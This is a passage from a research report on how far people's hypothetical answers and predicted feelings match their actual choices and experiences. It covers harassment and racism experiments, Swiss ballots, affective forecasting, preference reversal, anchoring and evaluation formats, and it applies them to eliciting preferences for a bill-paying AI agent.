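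Some of the widest gaps appear when people must confront someone. In 2001, Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance asked 197 women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked three sexually harassing questions, including whether women should wear bras to work. Of these women, 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one. The researchers then held what other women believed was a real interview for a research job. All 25 women who heard the harassing questions answered every one, although some politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know. Unlike them, the women who only imagined the interview didn't risk losing a job offer by refusing.

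In 2009, Kerry Kawakami and colleagues studied how 120 people who were not black reacted to racism. Some were in the room for a staged scene, and others imagined it. A black man lightly bumped a white man on his way out of the room, and in some versions the white man then made a racist remark. Participants next chose one of the two men as a partner for a task, or predicted which one they would choose. After a racist remark, 63% of those in the room chose the white man, but only 17% of those who imagined the scene expected to. Choosing a partner is an indirect sign of disapproval, since participants may have had other reasons for their choice.

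Jennifer Crosby and Johannes Wilson found a similar result in 2015 with a homophobic slur. Almost half of those who imagined hearing it said they would confront the speaker, but nobody who actually heard it did. The experiment had only 72 participants, split among three groups, and tested the same idea as Kawakami's with a different procedure.

### When a survey matched the ballot box

Hypothetical answers matched real decisions much more closely in Switzerland. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Before each vote, citizens received a leaflet with facts about the applicant, such as age, education and country of origin. In a 2015 study, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto asked nearly 2,000 Swiss citizens to decide on invented applicants with the same kinds of characteristics. They then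 compared how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chances in the survey and in the real votes.

The researchers tried several survey formats. Some respondents read a short paragraph about an applicant (a vignette), while others saw a table of characteristics (a conjoint design). Some saw one applicant at a time and others saw two side by side. In one version, respondents had to choose between the two. The table of two applicants came closest to the real votes when respondents could accept or reject each one. On average, its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the effects in the real votes. For instance, if being unemployed had reduced a real applicant's support by 10 points, a typical survey estimate would have been between 8 and 12.

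A reward model has to learn something close to these effects. The best format also resembles an ordinary preference query, except that respondents could accept both options or neither. In a forced choice, respondents always reject half the applicants, however good or bad they are. Designers of the bill-paying agent could copy the best format by showing two suspicious invoices side by side and asking about each one.

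The comparison has limits. Researchers ran the survey about a decade after the last vote, and attitudes might have changed by then, although that makes the close match more impressive. The match was in the effects of applicants' characteristics, not in the overall share of applicants rejected. Because the ballots were secret, nobody could check whether individual voters did what they said they would.

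### What made the difference

The Swiss voters decided much as the survey respondents did, by reading a few facts about a stranger, so the survey left out little of the real situation. A written account of a job interview, by contrast, leaves out the interviewer's face, the silence after his question and the wish to get the job. FeldmanHall's experiment also suggests that such details matter, since people's imagined choices came closer to real ones as the researchers restored more of the setting. The bill-paying agent's owner will probably decide after reading an alert on her phone. Designers can show respondents exactly the same alert, which is much easier than reproducing an interview.

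Familiarity may also have helped, since Swiss citizens vote often and some of the respondents would have remembered the ballots on citizenship. Hardly anyone has had to divert a trolley, and Gold and colleagues suggest that habits of thought that work well in everyday life may work poorly in such an unusual setting. But a familiar invoice can still involve a new decision, because the respondent has paid hundreds of bills without ever instructing an agent to hold one.

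The secret ballot protected voters from anyone who might object to their choice, but the women in the interview and the people who heard the slurs had to act in front of the offender. People seem to leave out the pressure of facing someone when they imagine a situation. Before his obedience experiments in the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram described the procedure to 110 people, who all said they would refuse at some point to keep shocking a stranger. In the experiment, 65% of participants continued to what they believed were 450 volts.

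It is also easier to predict what a group will do than what each person in it will do. Suppose 70% of people say they would hold a suspicious invoice, and 70% do hold one when it arrives. The survey has predicted the group's behavior perfectly, but if people's answers had no connection with their later choices, only 58% would do what they said (0.7² + 0.3²). Developers who train one reward model for everyone mainly need accurate predictions about the group. An agent that learns the wishes of a single family needs accurate predictions about individuals, and the evidence for those is weaker. People's answers were modestly linked to their own choices in the experiment with human volunteers and slightly linked in Dickinson's.

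These explanations are hard to separate because the Swiss votes differed from the staged encounters in detail, familiarity, privacy and the use of group results. FeldmanHall's experiment varied detail more directly, but it also changed the form of the question.

### Should conduct be the standard?

So far, a hypothetical answer has counted as an error if people act differently. Many economists would accept this, because they treat choices as the best evidence of what people want. But people also act in ways they wish they didn't. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people can have desires about their own desires. For example, an addict may want a drug and also want to stop wanting it. If an AI agent learns only from what the addict does, it will help the addict get the drug.

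The harassing interview is a strong case against using people's actual behaviour as the standard. Woodzicka and LaFrance found that women who imagined the interview mostly expected to be angry, while those who went through it were more often afraid. A woman who answered the questions out of fear may still think that refusing would have been right. If she had an agent negotiating for her, she might want it to object, since an agent doesn't get nervous. But her fear is still relevant, because she would bear the consequences if the interviewer took offence.

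The racism experiment is harder to interpret in this way. People who were in the room reported much less distress than others had predicted, so they don't seem to have been outraged but too timid to act. Perhaps the people who imagined the scene gave a flattering answer. Bostyn and colleagues suggest something similar about their mouse dilemma, where a wish to appear virtuous may have influenced hypothetical answers more than real decisions. But even a flattering answer can express a standard that the person sincerely wants to meet.

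The mouse experiment offers some evidence that hypothetical answers capture what people endorse, which a comparison with behavior alone would miss. Students who had approved more strongly of harming one to save several felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision, even though their ratings did not reliably predict it. Since 84% of the students pressed the button, we would expect this pattern if the ratings measured how far they could approve of pressing it.

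What people do also changes with the situation. Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, use Milgram's work to warn against building broad theories on one experimental set-up. In one variant of his experiment, two actors posing as participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 people went on to the highest voltage. A designer who wants to know what people really do would have to decide which situation to copy.

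Whether an agent should learn from what people say or from what they do can depend on why the two differ. Suppose a respondent says that the agent should hold any suspicious invoice for medicine. Months later, a caller who claims to be from the supplier threatens to cancel the delivery within the hour, and she tells the agent to pay. Her earlier answer is the better guide, because fraudsters create this kind of urgency on purpose, and an agent trained on what owners do during such calls would learn to give in to them. But if she pays because she has phoned the supplier on its old number and confirmed the new bank details, her decision rests on a fact that the questionnaire left out, and the agent should learn from that decision.

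Designers often won't know which of these happened. They could ask her some weeks later which decision she stands by, but knowing whether the invoice was genuine would affect her answer. When she first answered, she was probably already guessing which decision she would later stand by, because people who choose in advance try to imagine how they will feel about the result.

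## Predicted feelings compared with later experience

A respondent who says that an agent should hold a suspicious invoice may be comparing how ashamed she would feel after paying a fraudster with how she would feel after three days without her tablets. Both predictions are affective forecasts, which psychologists test by comparing them with the reports of people who have been through the event.

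### Forecasters and experiencers

In the usual design, one group (the forecasters) predict how they would feel some time after an event. Another group (the experiencers) have been through the event and say how they feel now. If the forecasters are right on average, the two groups' average ratings will match.

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) used this design with psychology students in Texas, who rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 students who had never been through a breakup rated their current happiness at 5.27 on average and predicted that it would be about 1.4 points lower, at 3.89, two months after one. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42, so they seemed no less happy for having been through a breakup.

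The two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of those who had been through a breakup had presumably ended the relationship themselves, and people who take breakups badly may do more to avoid them. Gilbert and colleagues therefore also studied university teachers hoping for tenure, a permanent post that hardly anyone wants to be refused. The teachers predicted an average happiness of 3.42 over the first five years after a refusal. People refused within the past five years reported 4.71, but there were only seven of them.

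A third study surveyed the same voters before and after the 1994 election for governor of Texas. A month after the vote, supporters of the losing candidate rated their happiness at 5.33, although they had predicted 4.07. They also thought better of the winner than before, although he had not yet taken office. The researchers reached only 25 of the 57 voters, so this evidence is also limited, but the three studies have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

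People overestimated the effect of bad events far more than that of good ones. Single students, for example, predicted quite accurately how happy they would be in a relationship. If the same is true when people judge an AI agent that pays bills, a respondent who weighs a possible fraud against an hour saved each week will overestimate how bad the fraud would feel but predict fairly accurately how she would feel about the extra hour. Her answers will then be more cautious than her later feelings would justify.

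### Why forecasts go wrong

One explanation is focalism, the tendency to think about an event and overlook what else will be happening. In 2000, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how often they would think about the game. The error shrank when students estimated, before making their predictions, how much time they would spend on classes, meals and friends in the days after the game.

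Another explanation is immune neglect. People are good at explaining away bad news, but they do this without noticing and so leave it out of their forecasts. Gilbert and colleagues tested this by giving students an unflattering personality assessment from either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians. The program's assessment was easier to dismiss, so students felt less bad about it, but forecasters expected to feel equally bad in both cases. Immune neglect also fits the difference between bad and good events, since people have no reason to explain away good news.

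The economist George Loewenstein described a different problem, which he called the empathy gap. People who are calm, full or free of pain find it hard to imagine what they will want when they are frightened, hungry or hurting, and vice versa. A related error is projection bias, which the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) defines as overestimating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive the following week, at an hour when they would probably be hungry. Among those who were hungry when they chose, 78% picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten.

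Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin put projection bias into a formula in 2003:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × u(c, s_future) + α × u(c, s_now)

Here u(c, s) is the utility of an outcome c to someone in state s, and α (alpha) is a number from 0 to 1. When α is 0, she predicts her future utility correctly, and when α is 1, she assumes she will feel about the outcome exactly as she would today.

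Suppose a missed medicine delivery would lower the respondent's utility by 2 units while her cupboard is full and by 10 once she has run out, and a fraud would lower it by 5 at any time. She fills in the questionnaire while her cupboard is full. If α is 0.7, she predicts that a missed delivery after running out would lower her utility by 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. Because this is less than 5, she tells the agent to hold the payment if she has run out, although in that situation she would want it to pay.

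Focalism and immune neglect make people overestimate how strongly they will react, whereas an empathy gap can make them underestimate it. A designer therefore can't correct forecasts simply by scaling them all down.

### Does the question create the error?

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, argued that the usual method makes people look worse at forecasting their feelings than they are. Researchers ask forecasters to imagine an event and then ask, "In general, how happy will you feel?" Many forecasters take this to mean how they will feel when they think about the event. People asked after the event, however, answer a question about their general happiness that doesn't mention the event.

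Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, 394 students who favoured one of the candidates predicted how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. In the days after his victory, the researchers asked half of them how happy they were in general and the other half how happy they were about the result. Among supporters of his opponent, John McCain, those asked about their general happiness had overestimated their unhappiness by 1.44 standard deviations, while those asked about the result had overestimated it by only 0.05.

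In a separate group of students who had just answered the general forecasting question, at least three quarters said they had understood it to be about the election. Levine and colleagues then asked students to predict their happiness after an exam. To clarify the general question, they first asked some students how happy they would be about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Among students whose grade was lower than they expected, the clarification cut the average error from 1.94 to 0.63 points on a nine-point scale.

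Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. When people who had experienced an event rated their general feelings, the average overestimate was 0.80 standard deviations if they did so after a delay and 0.16 if they did so immediately. When they rated their feelings about the event itself, it was 0.37 after a delay and −0.01 immediately. The last three averages did not differ significantly from zero, though 0.37 came close and is not negligible.

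Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They objected that the analysis by Levine and colleagues left out many studies that contradicted it, sorted studies by a faulty scheme, miscoded some of them, and averaged together conditions designed to have opposite effects. The sorting is open to question because Levine and colleagues counted any postponement as a delay, even a few minutes or a couple of unrelated questions, and so put Gilbert's laboratory experiments in the delayed group. Students in those experiments are unlikely to have forgotten the bad news they had just received, yet their overestimates ranged from 0.46 to 1.06 standard deviations. However, the overall pattern stayed the same when Levine's team recoded the disputed results.

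Both sides seem to be partly right. Two short clarifying questions removed most of the error about grades without asking students to think about the rest of their week, which is good evidence that many had misread the question. The remaining error looks genuine. Gilbert and colleagues also argued in 1998 that failing to foresee how seldom you will think about an event is a real mistake about the future, however the question is worded. More recent results are mixed. In the studies that Patel and Urry (2024) review in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, people usually overestimated negative feelings, but they overestimated positive feelings about as often as they underestimated them.

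The question "How bad would you feel if the agent paid a fraudster?" has the same ambiguity. A respondent may accurately predict how ashamed she will feel whenever she remembers the payment, yet overestimate how much it will lower her mood over the following month. It would be better to ask separately how bad each reminder would feel and how often she expects to be reminded.

### The right level and the right order

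Forecasts of feelings have absolute accuracy if they match the levels people later feel, and relative accuracy if they rank events in the right order. Someone who predicts 80 out of 100 for a party and 60 for a meeting, and then feels 60 and 40, is 20 points too high for both but ranks them correctly.

Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, compared people's predicted feelings with their later experience. In their first study, 209 people in Australia predicted each evening how they would feel the next day, then rated their feelings at up to nine random moments during that day. On a 100-point scale, their forecasts were about 3 points too high for positive feelings and 6 points too high for negative ones. Forecasts for a whole week were worse, with negative feelings 16 points too high. But the error in daily forecasts of negative feelings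 disappeared when the forecasts were compared with evening ratings of the whole day instead of the momentary ratings. People may exaggerate their feelings in similar ways when they imagine them and when they remember them, so a hindsight rating can agree with a forecast without matching what the person felt at the time.

Each morning in the second study, 69 people named and rated the event they were least looking forward to, then rated it again at night. On a five-point scale, they expected 0.16 points more negative feeling and 0.15 points less positive feeling than they later reported.

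Participants' forecasts in both studies had some relative accuracy. When people forecast that a day would be 10 points more positive than usual for them, it turned out about 3 points more positive than usual. When they forecast that one of the unpleasant events would feel one point more negative than usual, they rated it about half a point more negative. Moeck and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling, which concluded that forecasts tend to be inaccurate in absolute terms but accurate in relative terms.

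"Accurate" is a generous word here. Levine and colleagues report that the average correlation in Mathieu and Gosling's analysis was 0.28 across 16 studies. If forecasts and experiences both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher of two forecasts goes with the higher of two experiences is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and arcsin is in radians. For r = 0.28, this is 59%, and guessing would give 50%. The same conversion applied to Moeck and colleagues' results gives roughly 60% for two days in the same person's life and 66% for two unpleasant events. Ratings of feelings are noisy, which lowers these figures, so people are probably somewhat better than this at telling which of two experiences they will prefer. Levine and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 for feelings about the election result, but a good part of it comes from the obvious difference between Obama's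 supporters and McCain's.

Relative accuracy matters more when respondents choose between two behaviours. As with stated prices, exaggerating both options equally leaves the choice unchanged, so the label changes only if a respondent exaggerates one much more than the other. Suppose paying would lead to a fraud that causes a respondent 3 units of distress over the next month, and holding the payment would lead to a missed delivery that causes 4. She predicts 6 for the fraud, because shame is easy to imagine, and 4 for the missed delivery. She therefore chooses to hold the payment, although paying would have caused her less distress. The experiments with good and bad events suggest that impact bias does vary between outcomes.

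### Can anyone value an experience they have never had?

If forecasts fail because people lack experience, they should be accurate for things people do every day. In *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, Villinger, Wahl and colleagues (2020) asked 73 people how much they would enjoy their meals over the next two weeks, then had them rate 2,898 meals and snacks. The average forecast was almost exactly right, at 79.9 out of 100 compared with an average rating of 80.8, but individual forecasts missed by about 16 points. Some of that error was unavoidable because each person made one forecast for all their meals. Ratings varied from meal to meal, so even someone who predicted their own average perfectly would have missed a typical meal by roughly 10 points.

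Other evidence on familiarity is weak. Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues (2023), in *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases with a novel virtual reality-based paradigm*, had 30 people predict their reactions to 45 short scenes and then watch the scenes in a headset. People expected stronger feelings than they had, and they misjudged the intensity less for scenes more common in daily life. But the neutral scenes were also the most common, and within each type of scene the link between how common a scene was and how well people predicted its intensity was no longer significant. Past experience doesn't reliably correct the error either. According to *Time heals all wounds?*, people overestimate the intensity of their reactions even when similar events have affected them less than they predicted.

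The philosopher L. A. Paul gave a more basic reason to doubt predicted feelings in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She argued that some experiences teach people something they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they care about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. Most people think a childless woman should decide whether to have a child by imagining life with one, judging how good it would be for her and comparing it with life without one. Paul thinks this fails because the woman can't imagine what being a parent is like, which only parents know. Even if she could, she would be valuing it by her present preferences, which parenthood might replace. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

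Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, reasoned that if transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people's forecasts of their happiness after such experiences should be worse than other forecasts. They took the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected, dropped those that didn't fit, and sorted the rest.

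| | Studies | People | Average error (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative experiences | 4 | 926 | 0.706 |
| Other experiences | 44 | 4,104 | 0.697 |

The two averages are almost the same. Mathony and Messerli also ran an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out a difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 0.24, the smallest effect they found psychologists treating as clinically relevant, and the difference was well within it. They conclude that the transformative nature of an experience isn't what makes it hard to forecast.

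The equivalence test is less secure than it looks because it treats the participants as thousands of independent pieces of evidence, although there are only four transformative studies. Across the studies in Levine and colleagues' list that measured general feelings after a delay, the results have a standard deviation of about 0.4. With that much variation, an average of four studies would typically be off by about 0.2, nearly as much as the test's limit of 0.24. The data therefore can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

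How the studies are classified also matters a great deal because there are so few of them. Mathony and Messerli mention serious disease as transformative and a football match as not, but many events fall between these. Being refused tenure, for example, may end a career and change what someone wants from life. Reclassifying one or two such studies could noticeably change the smaller group's average.

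Paul could also reject happiness as the measure, since she allows that an experience may be worth having for what it reveals, even if it makes the person less happy. Mathony and Messerli reply that this value is part of her proposed solution, and that the people she describes do want to know how happy they will be. Their reply is fair, but a parent who rates her life at 6 out of 7 may be judging it by standards she acquired by becoming a parent. Even if she had predicted a 6, that wouldn't show she had foreseen those standards.

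Even if the result is correct, it is only modestly reassuring, because an error of 0.7 standard deviations is large and people would be equally bad at forecasting both kinds of experience. The analysis also compares group averages, and the study of meals shows that an average forecast can be accurate when individual forecasts are not. Nor does the analysis test whether people rank transformative options correctly, which they must do to answer a preference query. Still, nobody has shown that unfamiliarity adds much to ordinary forecasting errors, and designers have no good reason to discard an answer merely because the situation is new to the respondent.

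### Patients, the public and earlier selves

For decades, health researchers have compared judgments of illness made before and after experience, because hospitals and governments need to know how bad an illness is. In one method, people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the condition. Someone who thinks ten years on kidney dialysis are as good as four healthy years rates dialysis at 0.4. In a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance, the public rated dialysis at 0.39 on average, and dialysis patients rated it at 0.56.

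Patients may be right that the public exaggerates how unhappy illness makes people. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues had dialysis patients and healthy people record their moods on handheld computers at intervals for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, which healthy people failed to predict. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant similarly overestimated how much it would improve their lives, by 0.84 standard deviations in Levine and colleagues' list.

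The gap between patients' ratings and the public's is sometimes small. A 2006 meta-analysis found no significant difference, and one from 2010 found that patients' ratings were higher by only about 0.05 with some methods and by almost nothing with others. People who have had a condition also sometimes disagree with one another. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people whose colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, had been surgically reversed rated the condition lower than people who still had one. A designer who wants to use experienced people's judgments would have to decide which of these groups to believe.

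Some choices change more than ratings do. In 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy for three more months of life. Of the healthy people, 10% said yes, compared with 42% of cancer patients. This difference seems to reflect an empathy gap, since healthy people find it hard to imagine how much three months would matter to them if they were ill. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and the researchers did not follow healthy people until they fell ill.

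Advance directives, which record people's wishes about future medical care, come closer to the instructions that designers need, and they are answers about unfamiliar situations that somebody may carry out. A 2014 review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues found that a little over 70% of patients' preferences about care at the end of life stayed the same over time. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among older adults without a serious illness, and more stable for refusing treatment than for accepting it. A directive is a poor guide if the person would have changed it, though stability doesn't show that a wish is correct.

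Peter Ditto and colleagues found in 2006 that older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment soon after a hospital stay than they had at their previous yearly interview. Several months later, their wishes had almost returned to what they had been before. A researcher who interviewed them only soon after their stay might have concluded that experience had corrected a naive preference. The designer of an AI agent could make the same mistake by surveying its owners only in the week after it had paid a fraudulent invoice.

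### Forecasting life with an AI system

Few researchers have tested people's predictions of their feelings about an AI system. Julian De Freitas and colleagues did so with AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendly conversation. People who talked briefly to one felt less lonely afterwards, by about as much as those who talked to another person. People who only predicted the effect underestimated it.

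This result is the opposite of the impact bias in Gilbert's studies, but it resembles an earlier finding that people underestimate how much they will enjoy talking to strangers. In both cases, people may imagine an awkward start but not the conversation that follows. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The result concerns loneliness just after a chat, so it can't show whether people would still welcome a companion after a year or be glad they had come to rely on it. Foresight and hindsight ratings of chatbots raise the same problem of when to ask for the later judgment.

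A respondent who has never used an AI agent may reject help she would like or accept help she would regret. Nobody has yet measured which is more common for tasks such as paying bills.

### Borrowing someone else's experience

People can predict how they will feel about an event from someone else's rating of it, without imagining the event themselves. In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written. Others saw only another woman's rating of her own date with him. The women who saw the rating made errors about half as large as those who saw the photograph and profile. Most women nevertheless believed that the photograph and profile would help them more.

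The method worked because the women were students at the same university and met the same man in the same setting. An average over many earlier users would probably be a better guide than one stranger's rating, but only if those users resemble the person deciding. A retired man with a month's supply of tablets in reserve may be content after his agent holds an invoice, but his report would mislead a woman who orders hers two days before they run out.

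Designers who run a trial of the agent could record how families felt a day, a month and six months after it paid or held a doubtful invoice. They could then show those ratings to new respondents or train on them directly. They would need ratings from families whose agent guessed right as well as families whose agent guessed wrong, since people who have just lost money will judge the rule by the loss. When nobody has yet been in a situation, the nearest substitute is to ask people who have been through part of it, such as losing money to a fake invoice or running out of medicine. They know one side of the choice well but still have to imagine the other.

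## Answers that change with the way the question is put

So far, this report has compared people's answers with what they later paid, decided or felt. Researchers can also test an answer right away by asking the same question in another form. The form should make little difference if a respondent already knows what she wants, but it may determine her answer if she works out what she wants while answering.

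### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One pair looked like this:

| | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

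In the first experiment, 173 students were shown pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and picked the one they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. They had chosen the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time. This pattern is called preference reversal.

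Could the students simply have been careless? Suppose a share p of them truly prefer the safe bet, and that people report the wrong preference at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the proportion of cases in which both answers favour the safe bet, and d the proportion in which both favour the long shot. Let b and c be the proportions of the two kinds of conflict. Then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

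The first experiment gave a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, so no value of p fits. The same is true of the other two experiments in the paper.

This rules out only errors that are equally likely whichever bet a person prefers. Pricing errors may well be larger for the long shot, since a sensible price for it could be anything up to $16, while a sensible price for the safe bet is at most $4. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, found fewer reversals when people expressed a bet's value as a probability instead of a sum of money. They attribute reversals to both the form of the answer and random variation.

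Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough. The students priced long shots an average of $3.56 above what the bets were worth. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, a larger prize for the long shot raised its price but didn't make people choose it more often. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices.

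The effect has held up well. It appeared again when 14 students played for real money, and when Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. In 1979, two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the effect but confirmed it instead. *Preference Reversals* (2010) notes that these early uses of incentives changed the overall rate of reversals very little, though researchers still disagree about what incentives do.

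Some people keep both answers even after seeing the conflict. In an interview that Lichtenstein published, a student had chosen the safe bet over the long shot three times but priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. She described selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he preferred, and buying the safe bet back for 401. He would then have neither bet and 149 fewer points, and she could repeat the trades. He saw the problem and said he might change something. But he wouldn't have meant it if he had priced the long shot at 399, just below the safe bet, and he still thought he would be happier playing the safe bet.

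A reward model trained on this student's choices would score the safe bet higher, and one trained on his prices would score the long shot higher. More labels of either kind would reduce each model's uncertainty without revealing the conflict. Developers seldom ask for prices, though. Earlier work by Slovic and Lichtenstein suggests that ratings of a bet's attractiveness, like choices, depend mainly on its probabilities, so ratings may conflict with choices less than prices do.

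### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

An irrelevant number, known as an anchor, can change how much people say they would pay for something. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer might become binding. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

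A second experiment used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. After hearing it for 30 seconds, some of the 132 participants considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. The 50-cent group then demanded about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40, and the gap remained after nine rounds of practice. Within each group, people asked for more money to hear longer noises. Ariely and colleagues concluded that a person's first answer can be largely arbitrary, and her later answers look orderly because she keeps them consistent with it.

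Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) asked 200 people how much they would have to be paid to drink a mixture of vinegar and a soft drink. Anchors of 5p, 25p and £1.25 made no significant difference. He suggests this may be because participants said yes or no to a list of prices instead of coming up with their own. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. A repeat of the noise experiment, published in 2014, produced a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. A 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies found a moderate effect overall. An arbitrary number can probably shift a stated price, but is unlikely to triple it.

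### Paying the same for a hundred times as much

People valuing public goods sometimes seem to ignore how much of the good they would get. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how that makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on their answer.

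Critics pointed out that the survey also described these numbers of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, which may all have sounded small. In 1997, Richard Carson, one of the economists behind the theory of consequential surveys, reviewed other researchers' tests and found that people were usually willing to pay significantly more for larger amounts of a good. Both sides had a stake in the question, since Exxon, which faced claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, had paid for the bird study, and Carson had helped the state of Alaska estimate the damage.

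A statistically significant increase can also be very small. If people paid 10% more for every hundredfold increase in birds, a large enough survey would detect it, although doubling the number of birds would add only about 1.4% to the price. It is hard to say how much more people ought to pay, because someone who gives $80 for 2,000 birds can't be expected to give $8,000 for 200,000. The evidence supports the claim that people respond weakly to quantity in some surveys, but not that they ignore it in general.

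Designers of the bill-paying agent could check for this by asking one group about a suspicious invoice for $40 and another group about one for $4,000. If the same share of each group said "hold", the respondents might be reacting to the word "fraud" rather than to the size of the loss.

### Side by side or one at a time

When separate groups each judge one option, they can also miss a difference that would be obvious in a direct comparison. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged one candidate alone thought better of the first, because a number of jobs is harder to judge without a comparison than a conviction is. People who saw both preferred the second.

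In 1996, Christopher Hsee found the same reversal with prices. People shown only one second-hand dictionary offered $24 if it had 10,000 entries and was in perfect condition, and $20 if it had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People shown both offered $19 for the smaller dictionary and $27 for the larger one. John List found a related effect among professional dealers in sports cards, so experience in a market doesn't always prevent it. The replication record is good. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology experiments in many countries, included another of Hsee's studies, in which people shown only a $45 scarf rated it a more generous gift than a separate group rated a $55 coat. The effect was about as large as in the original.

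People who judge chatbot replies usually compare two, while a user normally receives one. A comparison can reveal that one reply leaves out an important fact, which someone reading it alone would miss. It can also make people care about a difference in length or tone that would not otherwise have bothered them. Hsee and Jiaying Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options overestimate how much such differences will affect their happiness. Neither format is always better, but side-by-side questions suit differences that matter even when users can't see them, such as a missing warning about a medicine.

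### Building an answer

Slovic drew these results together in his 1995 article *The Construction of Preference*. He argued that people have no complete ranking of everything to consult, so they construct many of their preferences, and that the form of the question affects how much weight they give each fact.

In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson described how people change the way they make decisions to suit the task. A person can weigh every feature of every option, which is accurate but tiring. She can also choose the option that is best on the feature she cares about most, or reject any option that fails a minimum standard. People tend to switch to these shortcuts when they have many options or little time. If a respondent has plenty of time and is asked whether to pay or hold a single invoice, she might weigh the size of the bill, the new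 bank details and the five days' supply of tablets she has left. After a hundred such questions, she might say "hold" whenever the bank details have changed. The shortcut saves effort and often gives the same answer as weighing everything, but the answers can differ in the hard cases that designers want to settle.

People improvise some answers more than others. In 1991, Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about what researchers find when they ask people about their values. At one end, people have a settled answer to almost any question, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they hold a few basic values and must work out everything else. He thought settled answers were more likely when a topic is familiar, matters to the person and has been widely discussed, and when its consequences are few and certain. The suspicious invoice falls in between. The respondent knows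 that she hates losing money and needs her tablets, but she has probably never had to decide how much risk of losing money she would accept to avoid going without them.

### Does practice reveal a hidden preference?

Plott, who had helped confirm preference reversal, interpreted it differently in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but may not know them at first. Faced with a new task, they act on impulse or misunderstand it. With practice, feedback and a good reason to care, they find out what they want, and their choices become stable. Braga and Starmer explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (2005) that, if the hypothesis is right, the odd results in surveys would be errors in what people state, not evidence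 against the standard theory that their preferences are consistent.

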